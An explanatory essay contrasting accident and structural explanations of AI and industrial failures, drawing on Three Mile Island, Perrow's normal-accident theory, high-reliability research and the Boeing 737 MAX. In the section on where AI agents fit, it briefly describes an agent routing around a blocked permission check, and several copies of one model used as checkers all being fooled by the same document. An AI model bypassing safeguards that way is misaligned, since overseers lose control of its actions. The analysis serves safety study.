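# Accident and structural framings of AI failure

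## What the two framings claim

People tend to explain harm done by an artificial intelligence (AI) system in one of two ways. Under the accident framing, the harm was an exceptional, unintended error that better parts, training or operation would have prevented. Under the structural framing, the harm came from the system's arrangement, permissions, organisation or incentives, and it will recur while these stay the same. Safety engineers and sociologists argued over the two explanations after industrial disasters long before anyone applied them to AI. The choice between them determines whether an investigator examines a model or a company, and whether the remedy is a software update or a change in who is allowed to do what.

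Suppose a health insurer's automated system refuses a claim for a treatment that the patient's policy plainly covers. The refusal can be explained as an error or as a result of how the insurer designed the process, and both explanations can be true. In the first explanation, the software misread a scanned diagnosis code. Such misreadings are uncommon, and better text recognition would have let the claim through. In the second, the insurer told its engineers to refuse any claim that the software could not match to a covered code. It gave the clerk who reviews refusals two minutes for each one and no view of the scanned page, and it set up an appeal that takes longer than most patients can wait. Under those rules, a misread code almost always leads to a refused treatment. Better text recognition would make misreadings rarer without changing what happens after one.

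### Terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering, but writers on AI use some of it differently. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines an accident in *Engineering a Safer World* as an event involving an unplanned and unacceptable loss. By this definition, car crashes are accidents even though everyone expects some every year. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, reserve "accidental" for failures that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and call a failure negligent if somebody could have foreseen it but nobody did. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes accidents as happening to developers who meant well and followed reasonable safety practice. Calling a harm an accident excuses someone in these narrower senses but not in Leveson's, so a person using her definition can agree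 that an event was an accident and still reject the accident framing of it.

In engineering, a hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm but has not yet done so. The clerk's inability to see the scanned page is a hazard even on days when the insurer's software reads it correctly. The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), instead defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to harm, and an incident as an event that did. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, counts near harms as incidents too (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. The broader definition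 of an incident, as a recorded event in which a system caused harm or nearly did, is more convenient for comparing cases. The engineers' sense of hazard is worth keeping separate, because an event has a date and can be reported, whereas a dangerous state can last for years without producing a report.

A component failure occurs when a part does not meet its specification. System architecture means the parts of a system, including people and organisations, and the connections through which they affect one another. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) counts human agents and institutions as elements of an AI system, just as it does software. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI development with earlier technological disasters, also includes procurement, incentives and cultural beliefs. With a boundary that wide, almost any harm will have a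 cause inside the system, so the definition favours the structural framing before anyone examines the evidence. A narrow definition favours the accident framing. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the International AI Safety Report for defining safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs, which directs attention to the model.

Authority is what a person or component is allowed to do and able to do, including stopping others. The two can differ. The clerk, for example, is allowed to overturn any refusal but has no way to tell which ones are wrong.

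### Reliable parts in unsafe systems

In engineering, reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents. Leveson's standard example of the difference is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft deployed its landing legs during descent, the movement generated spurious signals, which was normal for legs of that kind. The software engineers had understood from the specification that such signals meant touchdown, so the software shut down the descent engines and the craft fell to the surface. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident.

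Reliability and safety also differ at the level of whole systems. A chemical plant can make its product very reliably while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. A system can also be safe without being reliable, since operators sometimes prevent an accident by ignoring a procedure that would have been dangerous in the circumstances.

The lander's specification was faulty, and a better one would have saved the lander, so a defender of the accident framing can call the specification the faulty part. But the specification was faulty because it didn't account for how the legs and software would affect each other. Defenders of the structural framing call this architecture, so the two sides are disagreeing here about what the word "part" means.

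AI makes the difficulty worse. Leveson points out that if nobody has stated or assumed any requirements, there can be no failure, because any behaviour is acceptable. Kroll and colleagues report that machine-learning developers have widely abandoned the traditional practice of working out requirements before building. A language model may therefore do serious harm without departing from any written specification.

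### What people mean by "structural"

The weakest structural claim is that the design contributed to the harm. It can be tested by changing the arrangement, leaving the part alone and seeing whether the harm changes. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) cites controlled experiments of this sort on agents, AI systems that act through software tools. Models that followed the rules under text-only prompts broke them under identical prompts once they had access to tools. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) examines a case similar to the invented insurer. It tested automated review of appeals over prior authorisation, the insurer's advance approval of a treatment, and found that systems which decide in a single pass tended to overturn the refusal whether or not the case met the criteria. This default favoured the patient, unlike the invented insurer's,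 but it also applied regardless of what was in the file.

The choice of what a model predicts can also contribute to a failure. Kroll and colleagues describe a healthcare model that used past costs as a stand-in for how ill patients were. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. This could happen even if the model predicted costs accurately.

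The sociologist Charles Perrow made the much stronger claim that design makes harm inevitable in systems whose parts interact unpredictably and whose faults spread too fast to stop. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call his conclusion "overly pessimistic". They read Perrow as considering only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds backup parts and so makes the system more complex. Designers can instead substitute a harmless material, separate parts that need not interact, or limit the damage without knowing every cause, as when a ship carries lifeboats. This reply accepts that design can contribute to harm but disputes that the harm is inevitable, at least where a simpler design could do the same job.

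Critics are not the only people who call AI failure inevitable. Scott and Yampolskiy repeat the maxim that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. Because the maxim applies to every design, it gives no reason to prefer one over another. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) draws on Helen Nissenbaum's work on accountability in computing to warn that developers can escape responsibility for errors by describing them as unavoidable "bugs".

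The most demanding structural claim is that people tolerate the harm because it serves their interests. Perrow gives an example in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*. A large reinsurance company found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring carefully, so it enlarged its trading staff and cut its property inspectors. Losses from fires and explosions rose, but the trading gains more than covered them, and the public bore the cost of the extra fires. Such tolerance is hard to reconcile with inevitability, because a harm that someone tolerates is one that someone could have reduced. Proving the claim also requires more evidence than critics usually offer, because they must show that particular people knew about the harm, gained from it, and left things alone because of the gain. Showing only that someone benefited proves little, since nearly every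 system benefits somebody.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI developers face the same organisational dynamics that preceded the Challenger, Three Mile Island and Boeing 737 MAX disasters. They also argue that an organisation can follow all its safety processes and still produce a catastrophe. This can happen, but its likelihood is harder to judge from three cases that all ended badly. Perrow himself criticised this kind of inference, because investigators who find conditions A and B after an accident blame them, while nobody examines the plants that had A and B and ran without trouble.

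### Rarity and the better part

The accident framing also combines two separate claims, that the event was rare and that a better component would have prevented it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* relies on the second claim when it compares possible AI accidents with the loss of the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which it attributes to a single missing hyphen. Yet two of the remedies it recommends, defence in depth and staged deployment, change the arrangements around a component without changing the component itself.

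Rarity is the weaker support for the accident framing. An incident can come out of ordinary work in which everyone acted reasonably. *Normal incidents* (2023), an essay on software operations, observes that because an incident is abnormal, people assume its cause is abnormal too and look for whoever exercised poor judgement. Perrow called certain accidents normal because they are inherent in the system, even if they rarely occur. *Book Review*, an Ohio University course text on his work, quotes him: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." If the insurer's software misreads one code in a hundred thousand, wrongful refusals are rare, but the rule that turns a misreading into a refusal still causes them.

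Harm can also be rare because of luck. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, the US government calculated that American plants had had 17 releases with the same catastrophic potential in 20 years. None led to a similar disaster, because the other conditions for one, such as the wind and a nearby population without warning, did not coincide. Counting only catastrophes would have made the danger seem exceptional. Nor does the frequency of a failure show that its cause is structural. Perrow considers component failures far more common than the system accidents he is known for studying.

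### Four questions for every case

Since neither rarity nor the presence of a design flaw settles much, a comparison of cases needs questions that could come out either way.

1. Did each part do what its specification required? A part that broke its specification is good evidence for the accident framing. If every part conformed, the cause lies in how they affected one another. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) uses a similar division for general-purpose AI, between isolated failures and system failures. Where no specification existed, that absence is itself a fact about the design.

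2. Did anyone know of the hazard, or had the harm happened before? A hazard that nobody could have foreseen favours the accident framing, and recurrence favours the structural one. Atherton and McGregor supply a workable test of recurrence: a distinct event counts as a variant of an earlier incident if it involves the same system, substantially similar causes and substantially similar harms. Hindsight is a danger here. Shortly before a gas release at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia, US inspectors declared the plant very safe; afterwards they called it an accident waiting to happen. Warnings that people wrote down before the harm are worth far more than judgements they reached later.

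3. Would a better part have prevented the harm, or only moved it? In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. An AI system can move harm more quietly. *The Missing Variable* (2025) describes how a highly reliable system, paired with untrained and inattentive operators, can breed complacency. The accident framing gains support when the harm stops after the repair and no new one takes its place, which takes evidence from after the repair.

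4. Who or what had the authority to cause the harm, and who had the authority to stop it? *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) advises organisations to specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, and to restrict its authority as if it were an untrusted service account, a login that belongs to a program. If someone had the time, information and power to intervene and for once did not, the accident framing fits. It fits badly where nobody had them, or where the person who took the blame lacked them. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a nurse whose job is to check a medical chatbot, and who answers for the dangerous drug advice she fails to catch.

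Most writers on the subject combine the two framings, and they differ mainly over how much better components can improve safety. Leveson's accident model, as quoted in *System safety* (2018), includes interactions as well as component failures among the causes of accidents. Perrow thinks component failures are preventable and asks why organisations do not prevent them. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that the major industrial disasters were freak events, but say they do not dismiss technical work on performance and reliability. They also accuse the people most worried about existential risk from AI of ignoring the lessons of safety science. That criticism does not apply to everyone in the group. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes safety as an emergent property of a sociotechnical system, and calls it more fruitful to ask how various factors contributed to a failure than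 to search for a root cause.

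## Three Mile Island and the theory of normal accidents

Perrow built his theory on one event, the partial meltdown of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve was faulty, operators made a wrong decision, and the regulator had left known problems unresolved, so investigators could find support for either framing.

### How the reactor lost its cooling water

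At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps stopped feeding water to the plant's steam generators, which carried heat away from the reactor. Backup pumps started automatically, but no water got through because workers had left two valves in the backup lines closed, probably after a test two days earlier. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system. Within seconds a relief valve opened to release it, and the reactor shut itself down. Radioactive decay keeps heating the core after a shutdown, so the core still needs cooling water.

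The relief valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. The valve's light in the control room showed only whether the valve was receiving power to open. When the light went out, the operators wrongly concluded that the valve had closed.

The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor. They judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. That level was rising because steam forming elsewhere was pushing water into the tank. The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The top of the core boiled dry and began to melt.

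About two hours into the accident, a man arriving for the next shift suspected the relief valve and had a second valve in the same line closed. More than half of the core melted, but *Accidents, Normal* credits him with preventing the rest from melting and breaking through the containment building. In *Three Mile Island*, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the investigations of the accident. Several of the studies it covered found that the accident had a negligible effect on physical health but demoralised the people who lived nearby.

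### What the President's Commission found

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, which concluded that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor if people had not made it worse. It traced the operators' mistakes to poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. Kemeny later recalled in MIT Technology Review that a manufacturer's head of training said his most important improvement was to bar engineers from teaching operators, because engineers could not explain things clearly. Under that rule, trainees could learn which steps to follow without being taught by anyone who knew why the steps worked.

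The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island also found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it gave overall safety too little attention. If a safety problem affected several plants, the regulator labelled it "generic" and could then license an individual plant without solving it. According to GAO, the regulator had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had considered most of them unimportant.

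Eighteen months earlier, a relief valve had also stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote memos about the danger, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

The four questions give a mixed result. The relief valve failed to meet its specification, which supports the accident framing, and a better valve would have prevented the meltdown that morning. But the light worked as its designers intended, and the operators followed their training. The history of similar failures supports the structural framing. As for authority, the operators could have restored the water at any moment, but they had no reading that showed it was necessary.

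### Perrow's argument

Perrow wrote a paper on the organisational side of the accident for the Commission. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), he described the retrained operators, improved equipment and modified designs that followed the accident as useful but minor. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) explains why he expected them to achieve so little.

Perrow starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. Designs, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and surroundings all fail at times, so engineers add safeguards against the failures they can foresee. Occasionally, two or more small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw, get past the safeguards and baffle the operators. If the process also leaves no time to work out what is happening, the trouble spreads. Perrow calls the result a system accident, or a normal accident. In his account, Three Mile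 Island had four failures, any one of which the operators could have handled easily. Three of them had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device.

Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first, interactive complexity, is high where parts sit close together, share connections, feed back into one another and can be observed only indirectly. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex because a problem in the earlier stage can cause trouble in the later one. In a linear system such as an assembly line, a fault in the middle stops the work there and does not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end.

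The second property is tight coupling. A system is tightly coupled when its steps cannot wait, must follow a fixed order and can reach the goal in only one way. Supplies and staff are hard to replace, and the only buffers are those that designers built in beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise. For example, a university can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision the next term.

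Perrow placed industries on a chart according to the two properties. Some of his examples are:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities |

Perrow does not expect system accidents from dams, although a dam failure can kill thousands. When a dam fails, a component has given way and people can understand why, even if they can do nothing about it. He expects system accidents in the upper right cell, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled. He argues that organisations running these systems face a dilemma. Tight coupling requires central control, because only the top of the organisation sees the whole system and there is no time to consult, but complexity requires local control, because only the people close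 to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow doubts that an organisation can provide both.

Perrow argued that added safeguards do not solve this problem because they add complexity. For example, the owners of Three Mile Island had installed the light after an earlier failure of the same valve, and it gave the operators a reason to stop suspecting the valve. At Chernobyl in 1986, the test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. He concluded that society should abandon or sharply cut back some systems with catastrophic potential, and redesign others to be more linear and more loosely coupled.

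### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers often justify several layers of protection by multiplying probabilities. Suppose a plant has three safeguards, and each fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose that one condition, such as a flood, disables all three safeguards at once, and that it arises once in 1,000 times. The probability of joint failure becomes

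0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001001

or about once in 1,000. The shared cause has made joint failure about a thousand times likelier, and the usual improvements barely help. A fourth safeguard that the same flood disables leaves the figure at about once in 1,000. So does making each of the three safeguards ten times more reliable. Halving the frequency of the flood, by contrast, halves the risk.

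Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal the shared cause, because each would fail about eleven times in 1,000 trials and only one of those failures would come from it. To find it, a tester has to check whether the safeguards fail on the same occasions.

The closed valves at Three Mile Island were a small-scale common-cause failure, since together they cut off every backup pump. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out nearly all of the plant's backup diesel generators. Analysts can include floods in the risk calculation if they think of them. Perrow's claim is more pessimistic because it concerns connections that nobody has thought of, which are therefore left out of the calculation.

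### The high-reliability reply

Other researchers looked for organisations that ran hazardous technology with very few disasters. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick were prominent among them. Their cases included two US aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. They reported four common features: leaders who gave safety the same priority as performance, a culture of reliability, constant learning from accidents and near misses, and extensive redundancy.

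This work also offered a way out of Perrow's dilemma. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), such organisations centralise goals and culture while leaving decisions to the people on the spot. For example, a sailor who shares the captain's priorities can act without waiting for an order.

Dulac and colleagues doubt that these organisations refute Perrow. Roberts had proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that one can imagine a failure at every second of most hazardous work. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an organisation with a fatal accident every day could still count as highly reliable. They would compare accident rates for the same activity over the same operating time, and note that landing on aircraft carriers has a relatively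 high rate.

Their more serious objection is that the systems in these studies were neither complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit the handovers between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake in time. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert flights. La Porte and Paula Consolini themselves wrote that people in such organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. If Dulac and colleagues are right, the good safety records support Perrow's advice to loosen the coupling.

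The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in 1993, using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. This was a hard case for Perrow's theory, since no American weapon had ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan nevertheless found many close calls. In one, during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing a fence, which he mistook for an intruder, and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which signaled nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

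According to *Accidents, Normal*, Sagan judged high-reliability theory inadequate. Perrow is not a neutral source, but he reports specific reasons. The military organisations often failed to learn from accidents, and sometimes drew lessons that made matters worse, because groups within them were protecting their own interests. Sagan also found that redundant safety devices were often involved in system accidents. A supporter of high-reliability theory can answer that none of the close calls ended in a nuclear explosion. The record shows how easily safeguards interacted in unexpected ways, but we cannot tell from it how close any of those interactions came to a catastrophe.

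Shrivastava and colleagues later tried to reconcile the theories by applying them to different periods in an organisation's life. As Williams and Yampolskiy report it, an organisation may begin with well-trained staff and sound procedures, the period that high-reliability theory describes. Daily practice then moves away from the written rules as people find quicker ways to work, a process that the organisational scholar Scott Snook named practical drift. This causes no trouble while units work separately, but when an emergency forces them to act closely together again, they no longer know what to expect of one another. Perrow's theory describes this later period. Barkett and colleagues find a related process, normalization of deviance, at Three Mile Island, where operators had for years handled small anomalies with informal workarounds.

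Shrivastava and colleagues also observe that knowing an accident is inevitable is of little practical use without a time scale. An accident that is certain to happen within 10,000 years is no reason to close a plant that will run for only 40 years.

### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling?

Perrow listed traits but gave no scale for measuring them, so two careful people can place the same system in different cells of his chart. They can also disagree about which accidents count as system accidents. *Normal Accidents* (2000), MIT Technology Review's review of the book's second edition, said that Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill had borne out his warnings perfectly. But Perrow writes that none of the four was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had all made large and avoidable mistakes.

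Even the relation between tight coupling and interactive complexity is unclear. Perrow treats them as separate properties, so he puts dams, which are tightly coupled but not interactively complex, in the opposite corner from universities, which are the reverse. Dulac and colleagues say that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity. If they are right, there should be very few systems in the same corner as dams.

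The looseness makes the theory hard to refute. After an accident, an analyst can call the system complex and tightly coupled. If a system runs safely for decades, the analyst can say that it was more loosely coupled than it looked, or that its accident has yet to come. A fair test would have people rate the complexity and coupling of many systems without seeing their accident records, then check whether the ratings predicted system accidents. Sagan's comparison worked back from known events, so it was not such a test. The theory is more useful for finding connections to remove than for forecasting how often a system will fail.

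### From reactors to software and AI

Weapons researchers were among the first to apply the theory to AI. In 2016, Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, argued that such weapons would be complex, and also tightly coupled because they could act before a person had time to notice an error. Having a human decide before each attack adds slack, which gives people more time to catch errors. In 2018, Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, extended the argument to AI systems more generally and urged regulators to plan for normal accidents.

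Williams and Yampolskiy propose examining the properties of a system near an accident instead of searching for a root cause. They expect more normal accidents as AI components take on broader roles, because operators will understand less of what happens. An older example comes from control engineering. Adaptive controllers, which adjust themselves to the equipment they run, sometimes worked steadily for a long time and then suddenly began to oscillate, because they had received too little varied input to keep their internal models accurate. The oscillation supplied that input and the controllers recovered, so operators saw a fault appear and vanish for no visible reason, which had never happened with simpler controllers.

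They also warn that tools for explaining an AI system's behaviour can mislead, as two conflicting pressure gauges did at Three Mile Island. Other parts of their case are weaker. They write that any system will produce normal accidents at a large enough scale, which removes the distinction between reactors and assembly lines that Perrow's theory depends on. They also reviewed 92 recorded AI incidents, found some malicious intent in eight, and suggested that most AI incidents happen by accident, but the absence of malice does not show whether a component failed or several parts interacted.

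*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software, argues that both schools start too late, when an organisation is already using the system. It cites an estimate from military aviation that 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions are made in the concept stage. In the "waterfall" method common in defence contracts, developers finish each stage before starting the next, and operators try the system only near the end, when changes are expensive. An engineering psychologist who tested an early control panel for the Patriot missile defence system recalled that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money and fielded the panel anyway.

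The study's clearest example is the failure of a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991, during the Gulf War. A small timing error in the software grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. The system failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Technical specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long. The study denies that this was a normal accident because the cause was well understood. The Army lacked a link between the soldiers who knew how long the computers ran and the contractors who knew why it mattered. The case therefore supports the structural framing but not Perrow's theory.

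The study traces three other failures to early development decisions: the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003 and the collision of the USS John McCain in 2017. In its fourth case study, which partly tests this argument, software that developers had repeatedly revised with its users performed better during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. But one success offers little basis for comparison, and an evacuation differs from air defence in many other ways.

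### Where AI agents fit on the chart

Current AI agents have most of the traits Perrow lists for complexity. Developers cannot fully trace why a language model produces a particular output. An agent's supervisor often relies on the agent's own summary of its work, which is as indirect as the light at Three Mile Island. Agents also read files and messages that they or other agents wrote earlier, so an error can return as an input. Many agents also run on the same model. If a company uses three copies of one model to check an agent's work, a misleading document that deceives the first copy may well deceive the other two, so the calculation for independent safeguards no longer applies.

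It is less clear how tightly coupled AI agents are. An agent can carry out many actions before a person has read the first, which leaves little time to step in. But by Perrow's criteria, agents also show signs of loose coupling. Their steps rarely have a fixed order, and they can usually reach a goal in several ways. Operators can also restore files from a backup, and can pause an agent without the risk of overheating that follows a reactor shutdown.

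One of those signs, the availability of alternative methods, may be misleading for agents. Perrow counts alternatives as slack because they give operators a way around a failed part, but an agent is a component that can use them itself. If a permission check blocks one route to a file, the agent may try another, so the flexibility that helps it recover from an error can also let it bypass a safeguard. Perrow's chart does not account for this, since a mechanical part such as a valve does not look for alternatives.

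Coupling also depends largely on permissions, so it can differ between two uses of the same model. An agent that drafts changes for a programmer to approve is loosely coupled to a company's live systems. If the company lets the same agent make those changes directly, with no delay and no backup outside the agent's reach, the coupling becomes tight, even though the model is no more complex.

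## The Boeing 737 MAX and safety as a control problem

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had given the software more control over the plane late in development, so an investigator has to examine what the company allowed the software to do as well as what broke. Leveson's method of safety analysis is designed for such cases.

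### The software and the two crashes

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It monitored the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grew too large, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

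The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, MCAS was originally able to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only in conditions that airline flights rarely meet. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS act at lower speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees.

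That maximum did not cap the total movement. When it cleared the MAX to fly again, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) explained that pilots could counter MCAS with an electric switch that moved the stabiliser back, but MCAS reset when they released the switch. If the sensor reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser by another fixed amount, regardless of its position. After several repetitions, the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator, the hinged surface that they move with the control column.

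The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Indonesia replaced a sensor with a refurbished one that a repair shop had miscalibrated. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported the warnings he had seen but not that the crew had used the cutout switches. On 29 October 2018, a new crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began to give false readings soon after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and all 157 people on board died.

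### Did the software meet its specification?

As Boeing had designed it to do, the software lowered the nose in response to a high reading, and did so again after each reset. The FAA lists the repetition as a feature of the control rules, not as a programming error. A draft FAA review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS, but no "noncompliances". But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says the unrecoverable dives violated Boeing's internal design requirements for MCAS. The software therefore broke a general requirement while following the detailed rules that should have served it.

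Other parts did fail. One sensor was miscalibrated, and the alert that should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. Boeing had meant the alert to be standard. An installation test in the existing maintenance manual would have revealed the miscalibration, but investigators could not establish that anyone had performed it properly. The accident framing therefore explains a good deal of the Lion Air crash.

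It explains the two crashes less well when they are considered together. The second involved another airline and an aircraft with no known technical problems. Angle-of-attack sensors sit outside the fuselage, where birds and boarding bridges can hit them. The committee cites a Bloomberg analysis that found at least 140 cases of such damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s. Boeing could expect some sensors to fail, and its design let a single sensor failure start a dive.

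### What Boeing and the regulator knew

JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that competition from Airbus's A320neo had pressured Boeing to cut costs and keep to its schedule. One of the programme's main goals was to let pilots of the previous 737 move to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013, Boeing employees noted that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing Speed Trim system.

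Boeing also had test results that pointed to the danger. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the outcome "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds, according to Courthouse News. Boeing recorded the result in internal documents but never gave it to the FAA, and no rule required it to. In December 2015, an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations, an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position.

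Boeing had built a more cautious version of MCAS for a military tanker, the KC-46. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the control column.

On 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved the wider authority for MCAS. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An FAA official agreed, unaware of the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not determine whether the Boeing pilot knew of it. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91 certification plans to Boeing, whose employees did the work on the agency's behalf. The FAA at first kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS but later delegated those too. An international panel of regulators concluded that disconnected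 groups at the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments.

Boeing denies hiding anything. It says it repeatedly mentioned MCAS to regulators and described it as new. It also says its experts considered whether a faulty sensor could cause repeated activations, and judged that crews could cope using familiar procedures. The committee found it difficult to know whether Boeing had meant to deceive.

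### Leveson's method, applied to MCAS

Leveson's accident model, Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), treats safety as a matter of keeping a system within limits. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) explains its main concepts. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. The controller has a rule for choosing actions, called the control algorithm, and a picture of the process's current state, called the process model. An accident can follow from a bad rule, a false picture or missing feedback even if every part works. Controllers also control one another, and the whole chain is called the control structure.

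Leveson and John Thomas based System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of finding hazards, on this model. An analyst first lists the losses that people want to avoid, here the deaths of passengers and crew and the destruction of the aircraft, and then identifies the hazards. For MCAS, the main hazard is that the nose points down further than the pilots can correct. A false sensor reading comes later, among the causes, because a well-designed aircraft can receive one and keep flying safely.

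The analyst then draws the control structure. A simplified version for the MAX has four levels, shown here with the lowest first:

| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it receives | Weakness before the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | The stabiliser | Readings from one sensor | No comparison with the second sensor |
| Pilots | The aircraft, including power to the stabiliser | Instruments, warnings, the feel of the controls | No description of MCAS in their manual |
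| Boeing | The design of MCAS and the manual | Simulator and flight tests | Worrying test results did not change the design |
| FAA | Certification and training requirements | Boeing's documents and briefings | Some documents omitted the low-speed redesign |

The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. STPA describes each one in five parts: the controller, the type (whether the danger lies in taking the action, omitting it or mistiming it), the action, the circumstances, and the resulting hazard. For example, MCAS (the controller) gives (the type) a nose-down command (the action) when the true angle of attack is normal (the circumstances), so the nose drops too far (the hazard). Other unsafe control actions include MCAS repeating a command that the pilots have just countered, the pilots cutting the power too late and, at a higher level, the FAA letting Boeing drop MCAS from the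 manual just after Boeing has strengthened the system.

Finally, the analyst asks how each unsafe action could come about. MCAS acts on false data because nothing checks the one sensor it uses. It activates repeatedly because it resets whenever the pilots release the switch. Pilots respond late because they do not know MCAS exists, and because the same sensor fault triggers a stall warning and false speed and altitude readings. The FAA official's information is outdated because nobody has reported the redesign.

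The analysis also bears on whether the crews were to blame. They had a way to stop MCAS, and the crew on a flight the day before flight 610 did so with the help of a third pilot. The captain of flight 610 had more than 5,100 hours on 737s but did not know what the earlier crew had done.

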